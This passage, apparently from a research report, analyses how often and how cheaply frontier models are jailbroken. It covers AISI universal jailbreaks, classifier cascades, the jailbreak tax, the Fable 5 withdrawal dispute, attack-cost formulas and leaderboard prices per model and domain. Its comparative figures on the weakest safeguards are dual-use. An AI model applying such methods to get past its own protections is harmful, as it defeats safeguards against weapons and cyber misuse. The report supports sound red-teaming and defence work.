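Four of the 13 methods found against the older pair got the model to answer all eight questions, as did one against the exchange classifier. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that did. This is encouraging, but nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, and Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme later did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner therefore shows what its participants could do in the time they spent, and more skilled attackers may do better.

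### What testers found before recent releases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards on several OpenAI models before release. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

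The institute tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the reported weaknesses after each one. OpenAI confirms in the system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

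The safeguards it broke were more elaborate than those on earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, has classifiers that monitor its activations. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Another classifier detects conversations about biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules.

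The institute's testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that applies the rules, knew the exact wording of those rules, and saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they provide little information about p/(p + d), because d is zero for a tester whose account is safe from bans.

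OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the problems with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's rate fell to 10.0%, and after further changes it fell to 0%.

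That 0% applies to one known attack. It is weak evidence about attacks OpenAI has not seen, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks. The institute's repeated successes are better evidence about unseen attacks, although the institute had unusual access.

To make GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI put more effort into training the model to refuse and into safeguards that account for a user's other conversations. An attacker who starts a new conversation after each failure is therefore less likely to look like a new user.

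Anthropic also uses activations to protect its Fable models. According to SC Media, Fable 5 screens activations first and then uses a classifier, and the system either blocks a suspicious cybersecurity request or sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, so a lower p partly reflects how much inconvenience the developer will accept for its customers.

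After a reported jailbreak led to the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that it blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a block. If 1% of attempts get through at random and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If every block ended the account, the chance of any success on that account would be 1%.

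Outside testing has also become less regular. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK's safety testing institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, does cover testing by the institute, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists that testing under alignment. Alignment tests examine whether the model misbehaves on its own, so they don't fill the gap in evidence about jailbreaks.

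### Whether layered safeguards only delay attackers

The UK institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, which is the strongest evidence that safeguards only delay attackers. Davies, whose team does this testing, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue. Theoretical limits on filters also mean that a developer cannot prove a filter will stop every attack while leaving the model useful.

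But the delay has grown. Davies compared two models released six months apart, and the later one took his team about 40 times as long to break. He credits targeted work by developers, including classifiers, rather than the models' growing intelligence. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. This is some reason to doubt Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that human attackers will become ineffective as models improve.

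Progress has also been narrow. On one model, Davies's team took about 30 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse as for other harmful requests, because the developer had concentrated its safeguards on biology. Jailbreaking some providers' models also took about ten times as long as jailbreaking others, and an attacker can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards among those whose models have the necessary capability. None of these safeguards protects a model whose weights the attacker can download and modify.

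How much a delay is worth depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose an attacker takes an average time T to find a universal jailbreak, uses it for an average time L until the provider blocks it, and then starts searching again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

L/(L + T)

If T, the time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, is 7 hours and the provider takes a week to block each one, the attacker has a working jailbreak 96% of the time. That falls to 50% if the provider blocks each one in 7 hours, and to about 7% if T also rises to 100 hours. Slowing discovery therefore helps much more when the provider also detects and fixes jailbreaks quickly. This calculation leaves out jailbreaks that attackers share, which save others the search but may also be easier for the provider to notice.

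OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. By that standard, the institute's results for GPT-5.6 are disappointing, because a few hours is not much for a skilled team, even with privileged access. The results do not show how well an attacker without that access would do against the complete system, including its bans. The system card lists the actions OpenAI may take against an account but gives no estimate of d, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate the effect of bans.

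## What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attacker who gets past the refusals, classifiers and account checks may still get a useless answer. The model may have written something vague, answered a garbled version of the question or made a mistake that a non-expert would miss. A lenient judge counts all of these as successful jailbreaks.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier study, which had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The earlier study's example appeared to show GPT-4 starting to give bomb-making instructions, but the text was cut short. In the reproduction, most of GPT-4's full replies were empty or incoherent, and its bomb-making answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

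### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests and a judge that grades the quality of the replies. The requests fall into six categories that the major providers all prohibit. Each has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. The judge is a language model. It first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

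score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. An incoherent reply scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that looks for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher than the people did, on average. The StrongREJECT judge and the HarmBench classifier each scored them only 0.01 higher.

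Most jailbreaks looked much weaker under this judge than in the papers that introduced them. On GPT-4o, only six of the 37 methods tested averaged above 0.3. But taking the best of the 37 replies to each request gave an average of 0.95. Low average quality therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try many methods and recognise a good answer.

The judge was still in use in 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two others and found it the strictest, even though its instructions are to choose the higher rating when in doubt. Its main weakness is that it rates how convincing an answer is, and a fluent answer can be convincing but wrong.

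### The jailbreak tax

Measuring how often a jailbroken model answers correctly requires questions with known answers and an unrestricted version of the same model for comparison. Researchers rarely have either for dangerous requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's safety training would make it refuse. They then applied eight kinds of attack and checked whether the answers were correct.

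The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school mathematics problems. The worst attack in one test had a tax of 91%, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered.

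The tax varied widely between attacks. Filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced the model's accuracy only a little, but it got past the refusals on the biology questions less than 20% of the time. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the request reduced accuracy the most, with a tax of up to 92% on mathematics. Two of them got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time. The largest loss of accuracy on that model was 26%.

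An attack's success rate (ASR) did not predict its tax, so ranking attacks by ASR can give the wrong impression of how useful their answers are. Rewriting attacks were usually the most successful for a given amount of compute in experiments by Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, and Souly and colleagues gave attacks of this kind their highest quality scores. Those scores and the high tax on rewriting attacks may both be accurate, because a rewritten request can draw a detailed answer to a slightly different question. Such an answer could score well for specificity and convincingness but would be marked wrong on a mathematics test.

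The tax also reduces what an attacker gains from repeated attempts. If an attempt gets an answer with probability p, and a share u of those answers is correct, the chance of a correct answer is p × u. With p = 10% and u = 8%, this is 0.8% per attempt. If attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but they also produce about nine wrong answers on average. An attacker who can check the answers, perhaps by running code, loses only time, but one who cannot check them may be no better off after 100 attempts than after one.

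### Whether current models still pay it

Newer models lose less accuracy, at least under some attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using harmless multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards for Anthropic's bug bounty or for the British and American government institutes. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, to avoid understating what an attacker could get.

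Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even with that loss, it did better on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and a model that cannot decode a question has little chance of answering it. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

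Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size. Llama 3.1 405B had about the same jailbreak tax as the 8B and 70B versions. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that are fixed templates or precomputed text, not the rewriting attacks that had the highest tax in 2025. The 7.7% figure therefore does not show that a current model keeps its accuracy under those attacks.

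The loss also varies by task. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall, but by 21.8% on a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked through a task as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Small losses can build up over a long task. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten 35% of the time. A 7.7% loss of accuracy at each step lowers that to 16%.

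Multiple-choice tests can also understate the damage, since a model that guesses among four options is still right a quarter of the time. Guessing guarantees no such minimum accuracy when someone asks for written instructions.

Boundary point jailbreaking, an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in early 2026, had a low tax and usually got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, the classifier failed to block it 92–100% of the time, depending on the model, while the loss of accuracy on harmless questions stayed below 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, whether they reduced accuracy a little or a lot. The 92–100% figure may overstate the attack's success because it includes any exchanges in which the classifier blocked nothing but the model itself refused. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers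 not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

### The limit set by knowledge

No prompt can make a model do something it is incapable of doing. Souly and colleagues say a model gives useful help only if it is both willing to answer and capable of answering well, and a jailbreak works on willingness. One older test set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which Souly and colleagues hope has never been in any model's training data. A jailbroken model might still answer confidently, and a judge without the relevant knowledge might accept the answer. ASR@N could then reach 100% on requests for which the model gives practically no useful help.

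A developer can try to lower this limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is likely to work best in subjects where success depends on specific facts that a model cannot infer. It may work less well for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill, because removing that skill would also spoil the model for ordinary work.

Unlike refusal training and classifiers, removing knowledge from a model still has an effect when an attacker downloads the weights and disables the model's refusals. The attacker would have to put the missing material back, through further training or in the prompt.

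### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable public models went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over the value of jailbroken answers. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

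On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report by its own researchers, who had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and had written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them.

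Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both versions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

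Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access, as well as the jailbreak, among the reported causes of the government's response. The severity of that response is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

Both sides agreed that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but disagreed about whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. Sources told Axios that the report showed access to parts of the model that threatened national security, and an official said that no other model had reached the same level. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed with the company, saying that the researchers had asked the kind of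 questions that people need to ask when defending their own software.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

This is good evidence that the answers in the report were worth little to an attacker who already had a weaker model. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a strong model and a weak one look alike on problems that both can solve. Testing the technique would require problems that only the strong model can solve. Anthropic also had an obvious stake in the result, and CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested on 26 June.

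Accounts of what the government demanded also differ. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

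Fixing one known jailbreak is a far smaller demand than building a model that nobody can jailbreak. Axios mentions the larger demand only as one possible resolution, and adds that it may be impossible. The reported settlement terms do not include it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address" security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

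The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the added classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a user whose request is blocked might still get a similar answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that its safeguards need to protect only the abilities that weaker models lack, but it makes the 99% figure a poor measure of how much help an attacker loses.

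### Scoring how much a jailbreak matters

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. CNAS adds that the model's documentation described a jailbreak that the UK institute had developed within hours. If every model can be jailbroken, a government cannot decide when to act based only on the discovery of another jailbreak.

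After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Levels run from 0 (no real consequence) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Scores on four criteria determine the level.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
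|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers speed up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
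| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at level 0. The score also accounts for errors. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the criteria understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

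How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious without any change to the model or its safeguards.

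Amazon's technique would also be at level 0, whatever its other scores, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are conclusive. It would be higher if, as officials feared, it could have uncovered vulnerabilities that other models miss. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to a question that an independent tester could try to answer.

Attacks that need many retries score lower on the criterion for ease of weaponisation. This makes sense when a person has to write each prompt. In Best-of-N sampling, however, a program makes the retries, so an attack may need thousands of attempts but very little human effort.

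CNAS proposes a different set of four criteria. Three roughly match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. This would help separate a jailbreak that gets one good answer from one that keeps working through a whole attack. Preliminary results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model loses more of its ability in the second case. CNAS also wants the government's own testers, at CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce reported jailbreaks and judge their severity, so that the decision does not rest with the model's developer.

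## What an attack costs

If each attempt to jailbreak a request succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. The simplest estimate of the cost of a success is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by p. With p = 0.1% and attempts at one cent each, a success costs $10 on average.

Attackers have other expenses too. They have to check the replies, replace banned accounts and, before any of this, find a method that works. Adding these gives

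average cost per success = F/M + (c + v + a · d)/p

F is the cost of finding the method, and M is the number of successes the attacker gets from it before it stops working. Each attempt costs c, checking the reply costs v, and bans add a · d on average, where a is the price of an account and d is the chance of losing it. If only a share u of the answers is correct, the price of a correct answer is higher still, because the divisor becomes p × u.

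As a made-up example, suppose an attempt and its check cost one cent each, an account costs $10, and 5% of attempts lead to a ban. Each attempt then costs 52 cents, of which 50 cents is for lost accounts. An attacker who repeats a request with p = 0.1% spends $520 per success on average. Now suppose a universal jailbreak takes $700 of work to find and succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker uses it for only one answer, that answer costs about $701, but over 100 answers the average cost falls to about $7.60.

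Bans account for nearly all of the first attacker's costs and very little of the second's. A provider can raise the second attacker's costs by making universal jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner. If the jailbreak stops working after ten answers instead of 100, the average cost per answer rises from $7.60 to about $71.

### Why the last requests cost the most

The price of breaking a whole test set depends on how p varies between requests. Where the unbroken share falls as N^(−α), halving it means multiplying N by some number k for which k^(−α) = 1/2, so

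k = 2^(1/α)

With α = 0.4, each halving of the share of requests still unbroken takes about 5.7 times as many attempts per request (k ≈ 5.7), so three halvings take about 181 times as many. With the exponent of 0.256 that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to Gemini 1.5 Pro, each halving takes about 15 times as many.

The total number of attempts grows more slowly than this if the attacker stops working on each request once an attempt succeeds. In the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), an attacker who allows up to 10,000 attempts per request makes only about 700 on average. The total then grows roughly as N^(1−α), where N is the limit on attempts per request, and each further halving of the share of requests left unbroken multiplies the total by about 2.8.

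In that example, half of the requests break within about 18 attempts, but the average number of attempts needed (the mean of 1/p) is infinite, because requests with p very close to zero take enormous numbers of attempts. The average is infinite for any Beta distribution with α of 1 or less. An estimate of the attempts needed therefore has to specify the share of requests broken, such as half or 90%.

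For the same reason, getting a particular answer about chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra may take far more than 71 attempts, or be impossible, even though Gray Swan's single-attempt score for the model is 1.4% (1 divided by 1.4% is about 71).

### Nine dollars in 2024

In Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N experiment, 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on roughly half of the requests. The $9 appears to cover all 159 requests. It includes GPT-4o's replies and the automated judge, but not the researchers' time designing the attack and reading the flagged replies.

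For the cheapest models, the judge accounted for 95% of the total, so checking the replies cost far more than obtaining them. Making 10,000 attempts per request cost $866 for GPT-4o and $3,428 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Dividing the extra cost of each stage by the extra requests it broke gives the price of each new success:

| Model | First 100 attempts | Attempts 101–1,000 | Attempts 1,001–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
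| GPT-4o | $0.11 | $2 | $34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.21 | $3.60 | $50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.90 | $10.50 | $96 |

For GPT-4o, a success in the last stage cost about 300 times as much as one in the first. The real increase was probably smaller, because the program stopped sending a request once it had succeeded, yet the published costs rise almost exactly in proportion to N. Even the last stage was cheap for a criminal group, but each success answered only one request, so an attacker with many related questions would have had to pay for each answer separately.

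### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the cost of searching for a universal jailbreak, which is F in the formula above. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four flagship models in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The researchers started with 67 known techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add supporting material, 17 change its form, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

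The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half asked for specific technical content, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

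The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks (6%) for Grok 4.5 and 18 (2%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experience raised the shares to 77% for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 385 and 231 of the red-teamer's 500 combinations. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI's headline prices, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

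Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of combinations the attacker tries before one works and by the number of attempts per combination. They assumed the attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. They also allowed for near-duplicates, since ten versions of the same idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

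| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

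The prices depend a good deal on the choice of method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, compared with $206 in the table. It also describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain, but the tests found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Skipping the screening step multiplies the finite prices in the table by about five to eleven. Timm and colleagues found the same order of models under every setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

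Judge errors may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. A reply counted as a success only if three automated scorers all passed it. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this rule counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, including 33% of those in biology. If the judge missed a random third of the successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because ten of the red-teamer's combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the high prices for biology may partly reflect a strict judge.

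The scorers also did not check whether the answers were correct, so the prices do not include the jailbreak tax.

### What a price above $14,200 means

The $14,200 figure is based on finding no universal combination among 1,000 random combinations of the 67 techniques. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such combinations are universal. An attacker who draws combinations at random would then have to try more than about 330 on average, and trying 330 would cost an estimated $14,200. The real cost could be much higher, and if no combination works, the search will never succeed.

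The figure is the same in every domain where the search found nothing, so it mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. It does not show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. It is also a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

Other methods may be cheaper. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run across thousands of combinations, but noted that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in some cases within hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of expert work would cost $2,000, well below $14,200. The institute had inside access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, so an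 outside expert would probably have needed longer.

The estimates also leave out some of a real attacker's costs, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and do not count banned accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

FAR.AI plans to add models as they come out, but it does not appear to have published results for any later models by early December. The tests predate the release of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

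### Hours of expert work

The UK's AISI measures difficulty by how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model. The fortyfold increase comes from comparing two models, released six months apart, in tests of biological misuse. AISI reports that its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The later model took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. At $200 an hour, the cost of that time rose from about $33 to more than $1,400.

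The increase per answer is much smaller for an attacker with many questions. Spread over 1,000 answers, $1,400 comes to $1.40 each. Red teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe and classifier without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions. At the same hourly rate, that time would have cost about $350,000.

The fortyfold increase comes from only two models, so it is thin evidence of a trend. It is also unclear whether the rise has continued. The Decoder reported that the cybersecurity jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026 took six hours, close to the time a biology jailbreak took on the better-protected model in the earlier comparison. But developers have worked longest on biology safeguards, so the two domains may be at different stages.

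Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that they don't account for the attackers' experience. His team had spent two years attacking frontier models, and its methods improved as the defences did. A new team might need weeks for what took his team seven hours, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Experience can also hide defenders' progress, because a better-defended model may take no longer to break if the attackers have also improved.

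### Computing power on both sides

Developers also spend heavily on finding jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 per GPU hour, OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 cost more than $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's lower limit on the cost of breaking the model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a developer tries to find and block as many as possible.

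Howe and colleagues found that attackers have an advantage over adversarial training, but this assumes that both sides use the same amount of compute, which is rarely the case. A developer runs a round of training once, and it protects the model against everyone. Attackers who work separately must each run their own search, unless one of them publishes a jailbreak that the others can use.

When a safeguard runs on every request, the provider pays to check all users, while an attacker pays only for the attack. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and each costs one cent to compute, a safeguard that adds 1% to that cost adds $100,000 a day. A check that costs little per request, such as Anthropic's probe, can be worth more to a provider than a slightly more accurate one that costs much more.

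A developer can also have the model reason for longer before it answers. Timm and colleagues write that this generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more time to detect a trick and a monitor has more reasoning to inspect. They did not design their tests to measure this effect, but Conley and Chang's results for Grok 4.1 Fast are consistent with it. Longer reasoning lowers p and, where customers pay for the extra tokens, raises the price of each attempt. It also makes the model slower and more expensive for other users.

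### Why attackers may hold back their best methods

All of these prices come from attacks that someone chose to use or report. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that current safeguards look stronger than they are because attackers are saving their best jailbreaks. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, while waiting lets the attacker use it on a more capable model.

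The essay sets out the choice in a simple model. Let h be the half-life of an unused jailbreak, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the time in which model capabilities double, and assume that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting for a time Δ is

2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the jailbreak becomes more likely to fail, and the second rises as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

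Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

or no delay if this is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, an estimate by the research organisation METR of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is about 13 months, and waiting is worth 1.9 times as much as immediate use. With a half-life under three months, waiting gains nothing. Developers who fix weaknesses quickly therefore give attackers less reason to stockpile, though also more reason to use what they have at once.

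The argument explains why an attacker might hold back a jailbreak, but it is not evidence that many do. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, by analogy with secret software flaws, which have an estimated median life of about five years. Jailbreaks may not last nearly as long against a developer that retrains its models and updates its classifiers every few months. The argument also assumes that an attacker either uses a jailbreak freely or not at all, but a careful attacker might use one rarely enough to avoid notice and still have it later.

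Researchers also have reasons to keep attacks private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-author point out that probing a model for harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly apply. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, held back some attacks from its own leaderboard tests. Published results therefore probably miss some working methods, whether or not criminals are saving theirs.

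### Who is priced out

The leaderboard results suggest that people who can only use known techniques will struggle to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Many individuals could not afford a search that costs more than $14,200 and may fail, or would not know how to run one. A skilled red-teamer may need only a few hours to find such a jailbreak. An organised criminal group or a government could afford to run the search or hire a red-teamer, so cost matters less to them than the risk of detection and how soon the developer blocks the jailbreak.

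Attackers can choose the least protected model capable of a task, so the cost of an attack is the lowest price among the capable models. If all four models on the leaderboard could give the same help with a chemical weapon, that price would be Grok 4.5's $102, and making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change it. The leaderboard has no such price for biology, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

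Models outside the leaderboard may be even cheaper to attack. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged.

The high cost of jailbreaking a model therefore protects mainly the abilities that cheaper models lack. Cheaper models soon gain those abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute argues that such a delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems and prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available.
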